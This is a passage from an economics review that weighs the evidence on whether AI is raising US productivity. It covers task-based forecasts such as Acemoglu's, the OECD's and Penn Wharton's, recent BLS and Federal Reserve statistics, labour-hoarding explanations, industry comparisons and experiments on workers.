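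Online shopping also reached customers through devices that many already owned, but it spread slowly. In the late 1990s people widely expected it to transform retailing. It accounted for 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and took roughly two decades to approach 10%, because sellers had to build warehouses and delivery networks and shoppers had to change their habits. AI services need fewer warehouses, at least for office work, but their users also have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly any ChatGPT users had tried its slower "thinking" models almost a year after their release, though paying customers had access immediately. Usage jumped in 2025 when OpenAI made the program choose the model automatically.

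OpenAI also sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use AI. This would hardly be necessary if AI could already manage its own adoption, but the engineers may be working out methods that AI systems can later repeat elsewhere. The delay is likely to shrink most inside firms that can decide for themselves how to work, and least where regulators, courts or several organisations have to agree.

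### What would count against a J-curve

A theory that predicts weak growth now and strong growth later is hard to disprove, because almost any weak figure is consistent with it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors recognise a rival explanation, which they call "false hopes", that the technology may simply be less useful than people expected. This happened with nuclear power, which was supposed to become too cheap to meter. Both explanations predict disappointing growth at first. Past growth does not help to choose between them, because in the American data labour productivity growth in one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in the next decade's growth.

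The uncounted investment should leave traces, though. To hide one percentage point of growth in a single year, it has to rise by about 1% of GDP, or roughly $300 billion in the United States. If a year of someone's work costs $150,000, that equals two million more people working full-time on reorganising their firms than the year before. Hiding a point every year for five years would take ten million more people by the fifth year, or about two and a half hours of every employee's week. Firms could spend that much time on it, but managers would notice. If payrolls, training budgets and surveys of firms showed nothing on this scale, a J-curve could not be hiding a large gain.

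The timing must also fit. Syverson says mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it changes in the right direction at the right time, and the same standard applies to Brynjolfsson's harvest phase. A J-curve raises measured growth when uncounted investment slows relative to the assets already in place. But by Furman's account, most firms have yet to adopt AI at scale, so their investment in reorganisation should still be speeding up and holding measured growth down. Brynjolfsson can avoid this problem by attributing the harvest to the machine learning of the 2010s, as Rock does.

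Comparisons between firms offer a clearer test than national totals. San Francisco Fed researchers quoted in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) warn that a productivity boom is usually obvious in the totals only in hindsight. If AI follows the seven-year pattern of computers, companies that reorganised around it in 2023 should see their largest gains around 2030 and by then be clearly more productive than similar companies that started late. If they are not, and the late starters have not caught up by copying them, false hopes would be a better explanation than delay.

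## The view that near-term gains will be small

Some economists expect AI to add little to growth even after firms have had ten years to adopt it. They base their estimates on individual tasks rather than on the history of electricity. They estimate the share of the economy's work that AI could do, the share of that work that firms would find worth handing over, and the share of its cost that firms would save. Multiplying these shares together gives a small number.

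### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, made the best-known estimate of this kind. He based it on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, including $5 on summarising documents. If AI makes summaries 20% cheaper, the economy saves $1, which it can use to produce something else. Its total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by about 1%, the share of spending affected times the percentage saved.

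*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) multiplies figures based on two earlier studies to estimate that the tasks affected by AI make up 4.6% of the economy. Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to help rate how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu weighted occupations by their wages and concluded from these ratings that AI could affect 20% of the work Americans do. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that AI could profitably do only 23% of the tasks within its abilities, because for the rest the system would cost more than it saved.

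For the saving, he averaged two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40%. In the other, an AI assistant helped customer-service staff handle 14% more enquiries. The average is 27%, but this applies only to labour, since a firm still pays for its offices and equipment. Labour makes up roughly 53% of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The full calculation is

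TFP gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066

or 0.66% after ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. He classes at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the others, which reduces the ten-year TFP gain to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative. GDP would rise by more than TFP because firms would also invest more, but his upper limit for GDP is only about 1.56% over the decade.

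The first version of his paper, from April 2024, put the TFP gain at 0.71%. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that this was the total for ten years, and said he would have found 0.71 percentage points plausible. The paper appeared in the 2025 volume of *Economic Policy* with the lower figure.

The calculation is useful because optimists who expect gains ten times as large have to say which of its four numbers they think is wrong, and by how much.

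### The same method with other inputs

In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, changed the numbers. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. Their range for labour productivity growth, which also benefits from the extra investment, is 0.4 to 0.9 points. The top of that range is close to the extra point a year that would clearly be meaningful.

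Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) explain how they reached their estimates in slides also titled *Miracle or Myth?*. They assume that AI makes workers 30% more productive at exposed tasks, and multiply this gain by the share of exposed tasks in each industry and the share of firms that will use AI after ten years. In the low scenario, 23% of firms use it. In the high scenario, 40% do, which is about as fast as firms took up computers and the internet. For the high scenario, they also assume that developers connect AI to other software so that it can help with more tasks. They then add up the industry gains using a model of the whole economy that accounts for supply chains, through which cheaper legal work, for example, lowers a builder's costs.

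The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, stays closer to Acemoglu. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, keeps Acemoglu's 23% and still applies the saving to labour only, but he doubles the share of exposed work and lets the saving grow over time. He also adds an adoption curve based on earlier technologies.

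| | Acemoglu | Filippucci and colleagues, low | Filippucci and colleagues, high | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | about 36% (implied) | about 50% (implied) | 40% |
| Share of exposed work where firms use AI | 23% | 23% | 40% | 23% at first, reached gradually |
| Gain on that work | 27% | 30% | 30% | 25%, rising to 40% over decades |
| Gain applies to | labour only | labour and capital | labour and capital | labour only |
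| TFP after ten years | +0.66% | about +2.5% | about +6% | +1.5% by 2035 |
| TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.25 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points at its peak in 2032 |

The implied shares come from dividing the OECD results by the other two inputs, so they include the gains that pass through supply chains.

Acemoglu and the OECD's low scenario both use the 23% and nearly the same gain per task. The largest difference between them is whether the gain covers capital. Acemoglu multiplies by labour's share of costs and the OECD economists do not, which roughly doubles their result. They reason that a programmer who finishes sooner also needs the computer and the office for less time. This is reasonable over a decade, because a firm has time to move to a smaller office, but less so by 2030, when many firms will still be paying the same rent. The rest of the gap arises because the OECD economists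 count more work as exposed and include effects through supply chains. The difference between the OECD's two scenarios comes mostly from the adoption rate.

Arnon says the disagreement over exposed work comes from how one score is interpreted. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do, and scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to make comparisons easier. The middle group contains tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took its score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work, and left the group out because he counted only tasks above half. Arnon includes it with a weight of 70%. Using the original scores as weights puts exposed work at 38%, almost the same as his 40%. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better, and on its own it would double Acemoglu's result to about 1.3%.

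Even so, his near-term estimate is small. He expects AI to add 0.09 points to TFP growth in 2027 and 0.18 points in 2030. Interpolating between those years, AI would raise productivity by only about 0.6% by the end of 2030. This is partly because so much work is physical or personal. By his count, AI could do 76% of office and administrative work, but only 23% of the work of doctors, nurses and similar professions and 9% of construction work. He sees no potential to substitute AI for workers in 29% of jobs.

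Official forecasters have been similarly cautious. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to the think tank Third Way. *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), from the investment company Apollo, collects six long-run estimates, none of which exceeds 0.6 points a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the estimates use the same task ratings and few experiments. If those inputs are out of date, those estimates are all wrong in the same direction.

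### Inputs from 2023 and earlier

Most of the inputs predate today's AI. The ratings of how exposed tasks are to AI date from the time of GPT-4. The writing experiment used the first version of ChatGPT, and the customer-service data come from 2020 and 2021.

The 23% estimate has a different weakness, because Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, the recognition of objects in images, rather than language models. A factory that wants a camera to spot faulty parts may have to pay for a purpose-built system, which is worthwhile only if the factory is large. A language model serves millions of customers and can switch from contracts to invoices without being rebuilt. The share of tasks worth automating is therefore probably higher for language models, although connecting them to a firm's own systems can still be expensive.

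The OECD economists have since raised their estimates. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) uses updated adoption rates and estimates a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in labour productivity growth for the countries best placed to benefit. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and Schief put the possible gain in American TFP growth at up to 0.9 points a year, 50% above their earlier maximum. *AI meets trade* (2026), another OECD paper, includes the effects of international trade and estimates that AI will raise annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 points, depending on the country.

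The assumed gain per task, however, has not changed. In the supplemental appendix to their 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues review seven experiments, all of which finished by December 2023. The average gain was 37%, or 31% without the studies of programming. They call their assumed gain of 30% relatively conservative, partly because several of the studies report time saved, which is a smaller percentage than the resulting increase in output. Someone who needs 40% less time for a task can do 67% more of them in an hour. Expressing all seven results as extra output raises the average to 57%. This conversion makes little difference to Acemoglu's estimate, because his formula uses the cost saved.

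AI models now complete much longer tasks than those of 2023, so the share of work exposed to AI and the gain per task have probably both risen. Suppose that 40% of work is exposed, firms use AI for half of it, and productivity there rises by 30% for labour and capital together. TFP then rises by 6% (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30), or 0.6 points a year over a decade. If the gain is 50% instead of 30%, TFP rises by a full point a year. The method can therefore produce a large effect without extreme assumptions. But both calculations require firms to use AI for half of the exposed work and to gain as much from it as people did in experiments, which company results do not yet clearly show.

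### What the method leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. Suppose a small manufacturer has never translated its manuals into Polish because a translator was too expensive. If AI makes the translation almost free and the firm gains Polish customers, the formula records no benefit, because the firm spent nothing on the task before. Any other task that AI makes newly possible also has a weight of zero. Arnon lists new products and tasks among his omissions, along with changes in quality, which could be positive or negative.

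Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity by more than his estimate, but he warns that some of them are harmful. His examples include deepfakes, manipulative advertising and the arms race between hackers and security firms. He cites a study of social media which found that users would pay to stay on Instagram and TikTok if everyone else did, but would prefer that nobody used them. From this he constructs a case, which he calls very speculative, in which AI seems to raise GDP by 2% while leaving people 0.72% worse off. Such harms matter a great deal for welfare, but they don't support his forecast that measured growth will be small, because harmful products also add to GDP.

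He also leaves out faster scientific research because he thinks it is unlikely to produce large advances within ten years. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that AI is already changing research. In a 2026 study of scientific papers, researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5%. They also cite evidence that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew researchers towards proteins whose structure nobody had known. More papers may not mean more useful discoveries, and a new drug or material usually takes years to reach the market. Leaving out research is therefore a small gap in a forecast for 2030, but a serious one in a forecast for the 2030s.

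The simple formula also omits what economists call Baumol's growth disease, which could make it too optimistic. An industry that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, so further improvements there add less to overall growth. According to the OECD slides, the TFP of American computer and electronics makers rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Filippucci and colleagues found in 2026 that the disease would reduce AI's gains only slightly if customers readily buy more of what becomes cheaper, or if workers and capital can move to other industries.

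### Slok's argument from profit margins

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, looks at company accounts instead of tasks. In his note of 24 October 2026, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, he says that AI has "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech".

Slok had built this case over several months, mainly from profit margins, which are profits as a share of sales. He compared the "Magnificent Seven", very large technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Fortune (2026) reported in July that margins at the seven had risen from about 15% to 25%, while margins at the rest had stayed near 10%. In August, Slok (2026) looked at individual industries in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* and found margins that were flat, cyclical or worse. Margins at makers of consumer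 staples such as food were stuck near 6%, and health care margins had halved since 2015.

These figures are good evidence against a large and sudden jump in profits, but they cannot rule out a modest gain. Furman estimates that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total by July 2026, several times Arnon's estimate for the same period. If companies had kept all of Furman's estimated gain as profit, a margin of 10% would have risen to 10.5% at most. Margins move by more than that for many other reasons. The halving in health care, for example, began years before ChatGPT and would hide a small benefit from AI.

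Companies also may not keep the gain. If one insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, its margin rises. Once its competitors do the same, they cut prices to win customers, and margins can return to where they started. Output per hour is still higher, but customers have received the benefit. AI companies can also take the gain by charging nearly as much as their product saves. Slok could fairly reply that the first companies to adopt AI should earn unusually high profits until the others catch up. But if only a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, as Furman thinks, their extra profits could easily be too small to notice in an average of 493 companies.

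Slok doesn't rule out a later payoff. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI" and then "Maybe not." By July he attributed the delay to regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing procedures, much like the economists who expect gains to come later. His main worry is that investors have paid for profits that will arrive later than they think.

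The note attracted attention on Wall Street, where Goldman Sachs also published a cautious view. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that the bank now expects AI's contribution to growth to stop rising soon. In 2023, Goldman predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade. The two forecasts are compatible if the current boost comes mainly from rising investment in data centres rather than from productivity.

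## What national statistics show about AI and productivity

American productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but AI probably explains only a small part of the increase. Growth had already sped up before generative AI spread. Most of the further increase since early 2023 comes from more capital and more intensive use of workers and machines, and most of the industries that use AI heavily have not contributed more than before. AI may still have added a little. Furman estimates half a percentage point in total by mid-2026, which is small enough to be hidden by data revisions and ordinary fluctuations.

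### One strong quarter

On 5 November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (*Productivity News Releases*). On 8 December, BLS raised the figure to 4.9%, the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. Almost all of the revision came from output. The government had raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

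An annual rate of 4.9% means that output per hour rose by about 1.2% in three months. The first estimate implied a rise of 0.9%. The revision added about 0.3% to output per hour, but it looks four times as large because statisticians annualise quarterly growth. It raised growth over the previous year from 2.1% to 2.4%, but raised average annual growth since the end of 2019 by only about 0.05 percentage points.

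The 2.4% also depends heavily on that one quarter. In the three quarters before it, productivity grew at an average annual rate of about 1.6%, barely above the 1.5% of the 2007–19 business cycle.

A similar burst of growth a year earlier did not last. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9%, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds*. BLS had raised it to 5.2% by March 2026, as Reuters' *US productivity slows in fourth quarter* (2026) reports, but must have lowered it since, because it now ranks the newer 4.9% as the fastest growth since 2020. For the fourth quarter of 2025, BLS first published 2.8%. Less than three weeks later it lowered the estimate to 1.8%, the figure in FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.1%, according to the San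 Francisco Fed's productivity series.

Measured productivity growth also varies a lot across parts of the economy. BLS estimates that over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. Nonfinancial corporations produce most of the output of nonfarm business, where productivity rose by only 2.4%. Either productivity fell at banks and unincorporated businesses, or one of the estimates for nonfinancial corporations and nonfarm business is wrong.

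### When growth picked up

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Board economists who trace most of the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI, judged in November 2026 that AI's effect on national productivity had been small so far. They expect the effect to be large and lasting, partly because AI already speeds up research, but think most of the change is still to come. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

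The averages partly support them on timing. Li (2026) calculates in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a September briefing from the San Francisco Fed, that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. Combining this with the BLS average since 2019 implies growth of about 1.9% a year from the end of 2019 to early 2023, a rough figure because the two series differ slightly. By this estimate, about 0.4 points of the one-point improvement on the previous cycle came before generative AI had spread.

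AI is also an unlikely cause of the acceleration that began in 2023, because so few businesses were using it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey showing that 4.4% of companies used AI to produce goods or services that year. Employees may have used ChatGPT without telling their employers, but their productivity gains would have had to be enormous to affect the national figures. AI could more plausibly have affected productivity in 2025 and 2026, when many more firms had adopted it.

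### More capital and busier workers

TFP also grew faster, by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% in the previous cycle, according to BLS annual figures. This increase accounts for more than half of the acceleration in labour productivity between the two periods. But TFP growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, while the use of AI was rising.

These figures are not adjusted for how busy staff and machines are, but the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP is. Li uses the bank's data to break down growth since 2023, and the breakdown looks very different from that of the computer boom around 2000.

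| Business sector, yearly growth | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Part due to utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Part due to capital, utilisation and workforce skills | 1.3 points | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |

Since 2022, output per hour has grown one percentage point faster than it did from 2005 to 2022, but total factor productivity (TFP) contributed only 0.2 points of that increase. Capital and utilisation contributed about 0.6 points. During the computer boom, TFP accounted for most of the growth.

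The latest figures are weaker still. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, TFP grew by 1.1% in the San Francisco Fed's series, but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. The adjusted measure fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in the first half of 2026. Technology could hardly get worse that fast, so part of the fall must be measurement error. Nobody can observe effort directly, so the method infers it mainly from the hours each employee works. One year of this series is therefore weak evidence, but the same pattern over more than three years is harder to dismiss.

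Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, also found little growth in efficiency. He told Feng that TFP did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that it turned negative in 2026. But in the official BLS breakdown for 2024, TFP contributed the most to productivity growth, at 1.5 of 3.0 percentage points.

Data centres could account for part of the capital deepening, but the data-centre boom explains little of the productivity growth of 2023 and 2024. In 2024, the latest year for which BLS has published detailed capital data, information-processing equipment added only 0.3 points to the 2.7% growth in capital, less than it added the year before. Research and development, software and other intellectual property added 1.6 points. The boom may explain more of the productivity growth after 2024.

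The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the US is in a long period of high productivity growth. In its model, productivity growth alternates between a high average and a low one, each lasting for years. The probability of being in the high period was 57% using labour productivity up to the end of 2025, but only 21% using utilisation-adjusted TFP.

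They see some reason for optimism in the 1990s, when labour productivity also sped up before TFP. When they ran the model on data ending in 1997, it gave similarly mixed signals, although the boom had already begun. Today's weak TFP is therefore compatible with either the early stage of a boom or a brief spurt, and the model contains no information about what causes either.

### Surplus staff from the pandemic

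Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed case for a cause other than AI. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026), he argued that firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later let the extra workers go.

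Suppose a parts supplier has work for 95 people in 2021 but keeps 100 because it expects orders to recover, a practice economists call labour hoarding. If five people then leave and the supplier does not replace them, output per worker rises by about 5% without any new technology. This gain happens only once, whereas a technology that keeps improving can keep raising productivity.

Luck splits productivity growth into changes in output and changes in hours. Measured productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year after 2022. Output growth barely changed between the two periods, but the growth of labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year. If labour makes up about 60% of costs, that slowdown adds about 0.8 points a year to measured growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Luck finds that the slowdown accounts for the whole pickup in TFP and that technology's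 contribution was slightly negative. Capital input also grew more slowly, which is odd if firms were investing heavily in labour-saving technology.

Luck then compares the pattern with earlier episodes. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose because hours fell faster than output. Luck thinks the current period looks like 2009. From 1987 to 1995, offices already had personal computers but the gains had not yet appeared in the statistics. He rejects a comparison with those years because hours were rising then.

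This result depends heavily on the years he compares. From 2013 to 2019 the United States was recovering from a deep recession, and firms could hire large numbers of unemployed people. When BLS compares whole business cycles, hours growth barely changes, from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 0.5% in 2019–25, while output growth rises from 2.1% to 2.7%. In this comparison, nearly all of the extra productivity growth comes from output, the opposite of what Luck finds. However, the 2007–19 cycle includes the financial crisis, which makes later output growth look better.

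Hours can also grow slowly because there are few people to hire. Li notes that unemployment has stayed near 4.1% since late 2024 even though job growth has fallen, and infers that the supply of workers and the demand for them have slowed together. Unemployment would normally rise if firms were only shedding surplus staff. With so few new workers, output could hardly have grown by 5% a year, as it did in the 1990s, even if AI had made people considerably more productive.

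Labour hoarding can also explain faster productivity growth only for a limited time. Since 2022, productivity has grown 1.1 percentage points a year faster than it did in 2013–19. For surplus staff to explain three years of this, firms would have had to start with about 3% more labour than they needed, and the effect should soon run out. The slow growth from late 2025 to mid-2026 fits that prediction, but growth in the third quarter of 2026 does not.

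Some executives describe their own layoffs as Luck does. Mihov told Feng about a manager whose company had publicly blamed AI for job cuts, but who privately called them "right-sizing" after too much hiring. This is an anecdote, but a reason to distrust corporate announcements as evidence of AI's effects.

### Industries that use AI and industries that don't

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. Luck tested this with six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where growth in hours worked slowed after 2022 or where productivity growth accelerated through 2024.

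Luck then measured how far each industry had held on to workers through 2021. Industries that had kept more staff than expected slowed their hours growth most afterwards, and the relationship was statistically significant. Finally, he compared the two explanations in a joint regression, a calculation that estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed. In simplified form it is

slowdown in hours = a + b × surplus staff + c × AI exposure + error

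The estimate of b stayed clearly positive, while c was indistinguishable from zero for every AI measure.

This is better evidence against a large AI effect than for labour hoarding. An industry whose hours were unusually high in 2021, for whatever reason, would tend to have slower growth in hours afterwards as it returned to normal. Even random errors in the 2021 figures could produce some of the correlation. The joint regression also uses hours, not productivity, as its outcome. To show that hoarding caused the productivity boom, Luck would need to find that productivity rose most where firms had kept the most surplus staff.

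The industry data also end in 2024. CSIS accepts that AI may have had large effects inside particular firms, and claims only to rule out effects large enough to change productivity across whole industries by that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* of 20 November 2026 extends the industry series to 2025, so researchers can repeat the test with another year of data.

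Highfill and Samuels, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, obtained a result that seems to contradict Luck's. They compared the change in productivity growth after 2021 in the sectors where the largest share of firms used AI in 2022 with the change in other industries. Annual TFP growth in the AI-intensive sectors rose by about 2.1 percentage points relative to the other industries. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points on the same basis, with weaker statistical support.

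| Average yearly growth | Up to 2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9 |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

Labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before. The gap between them and other industries widened because growth stopped in the others, which AI is very unlikely to have caused. Total factor productivity accelerated in the AI-intensive group, but the figures are averages over only two years and eleven industries. In 2022, a sector counted as AI-intensive if about 7% of its firms used AI. If AI users produced a tenth of an industry's output, they would have had to become 20% more efficient every year to add two percentage points to the industry's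 growth.

The result also loses statistical significance when Highfill and Samuels classify industries by AI use in 2018 instead, with the estimated effect on TFP growth falling to 0.9 points. The 2018 classification changes only one of the five AI-intensive sectors, replacing education with finance and insurance. In 2022, a quarter of firms did not know whether they used AI. Highfill and Samuels present their findings as preliminary and recommend surveys with finer industry detail.

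Professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and much of the country's programming work, provide the best sign of an AI effect. Li found that this industry's contribution to productivity growth increased more than any other's between the pre-pandemic period and 2024–25. Information, finance and education also use AI heavily, but their contributions had not grown faster. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), total factor productivity added 0.3 percentage points a year more to business output growth from 2019 to 2024 than in the previous business cycle, and professional services supplied about 0.2 of those points. Since about half of those years came before ChatGPT, generative AI cannot be the whole reason for the increase.

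Some other industries with strong productivity growth are less obvious users of generative AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), TFP in mining grew by 2.5% a year from 2019 to 2024, as fast as in professional services. Retail and farming led TFP growth in 2024. In 2025, output per hour rose by 2.9% in retail and 4.4% in wholesale trade. Daniel Rock's idea that older machine learning is now raising productivity could explain part of the growth in retail and wholesale, since shops and warehouses have used it for years to predict demand. Online shopping and better logistics could also explain part of it.

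### The information sector

Productivity has recently grown fastest in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. Growth in the sector has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest figure is about six percentage points above average.

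The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker in the data the St. Louis Fed uses, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. If the sector grew six percentage points faster, national growth would rise by about 0.4 points.

However, the sector sells AI and computing as well as using them. A new data centre can produce a great deal of computing with very few employees, which raises output per worker even if nobody works more efficiently. Carollo and colleagues also note that AI developers already make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. In 2025, productivity rose by 12.9% at software publishers, after a 4.0% rise in 2024, but fell by 10.8% at wired telecommunications carriers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Software publishers may be writing more code per hour with AI, selling more AI products, or both.

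A productivity gain among AI producers is still real growth. Highfill and Samuels recall that economists eventually concluded that making computers and related technology was the main source of TFP growth in the 1990s, and found little evidence of wider spillovers. But fast growth at software companies is weak evidence about whether AI helps insurers or hospitals.

### Telling the explanations apart

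Hours can also appear flat while output rises because some workers were not counted. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes how American statisticians could miss the work of unauthorised immigrants. Many businesses include these workers in the headcounts they report to BLS. But BLS later corrects its job counts using unemployment-insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers and so often omit these workers. The correction can therefore remove people who are working while their output still counts, which makes measured productivity too high. This could have affected the downward revision of 2025 jobs that Brynjolfsson cited, though that revision had only a small effect on measured growth.

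Errors in price indexes can instead make productivity look too low. Statisticians estimate the real output of many services by dividing revenue by a price index. If a software company adds useful AI features and charges more, statisticians should count much of the increase as better quality. If they count it as inflation, they understate real output and productivity. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen and that new AI features may be part of the reason.

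The competing explanations predict different things about industries and about the next few years.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes its users more efficient | Heavy users speed up most, and the gain grows as AI use spreads | Professional services fit, but finance and education do not |
| Firms shed surplus staff | Growth in hours slows most where firms kept too many people, and the gain then stops | Hours fit through 2024, but the strong quarter in late 2026 does not |
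| Staff and machines are busier | Utilisation-adjusted TFP stays flat, and the gain reverses when demand weakens | TFP fits, but demand has not yet weakened |
| BLS undercounts hours | Better records add hours, mainly in industries that employ many immigrants | The size of any undercount is unknown |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The most useful sign of AI's contribution would be a widening gap in productivity growth between industries that are more and less exposed to AI, because a busy economy or a general error in the job count affects most industries together. Soto and colleagues track this gap by sorting industries into three levels of AI exposure. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which contains information, finance, and professional and business services, but that group's trend has not changed much over time. A wider gap would not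 prove that AI was the cause, since these industries could pull ahead for other reasons.

A large effect could show up in industry data fairly soon. Suppose that industries that use AI heavily produce a third of the country's output, and that AI adds one percentage point a year to national productivity growth entirely through them. Their productivity growth would have to rise by three points a year relative to that of other industries. In Highfill and Samuels' two years of data, the margin of error on such a difference in labour productivity was about 1.4 points either way, so a three-point gap would stand out. If AI added only a tenth of a point nationally, the gap would be 0.3 points, and it would take many more years of data to distinguish it from chance.

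## Whether time saved by workers reaches company results

AI makes many people faster at particular tasks, but most companies have not yet gained much from it. People overestimate how much time AI saves them, and firms have put only some of the time actually saved to use. How firms use that time could matter as much for growth before 2030 as further progress in AI.

### Experiments with individual workers

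Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that was introducing an AI assistant. Some agents got it earlier than others, so the economists could compare them with colleagues who were still waiting. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained very little.

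Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave an AI coding assistant to randomly selected software developers. Among the 4,867 developers in the trials, those who used the assistant completed an estimated 26% more tasks. But some of the extra activity was trial and error. Imas reports that developers tried to build their programs 38% more often, and that the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points.

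METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, got the opposite result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Sixteen people are too few to settle whether AI slows developers down, and an expert working on familiar code has less to gain from help than most people. But the trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own time savings, which make up most of the evidence on AI at work.

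All three studies tested older tools than people use now. METR's follow-up (2026), which began in August 2025, came closer to current practice because many developers had started using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more.

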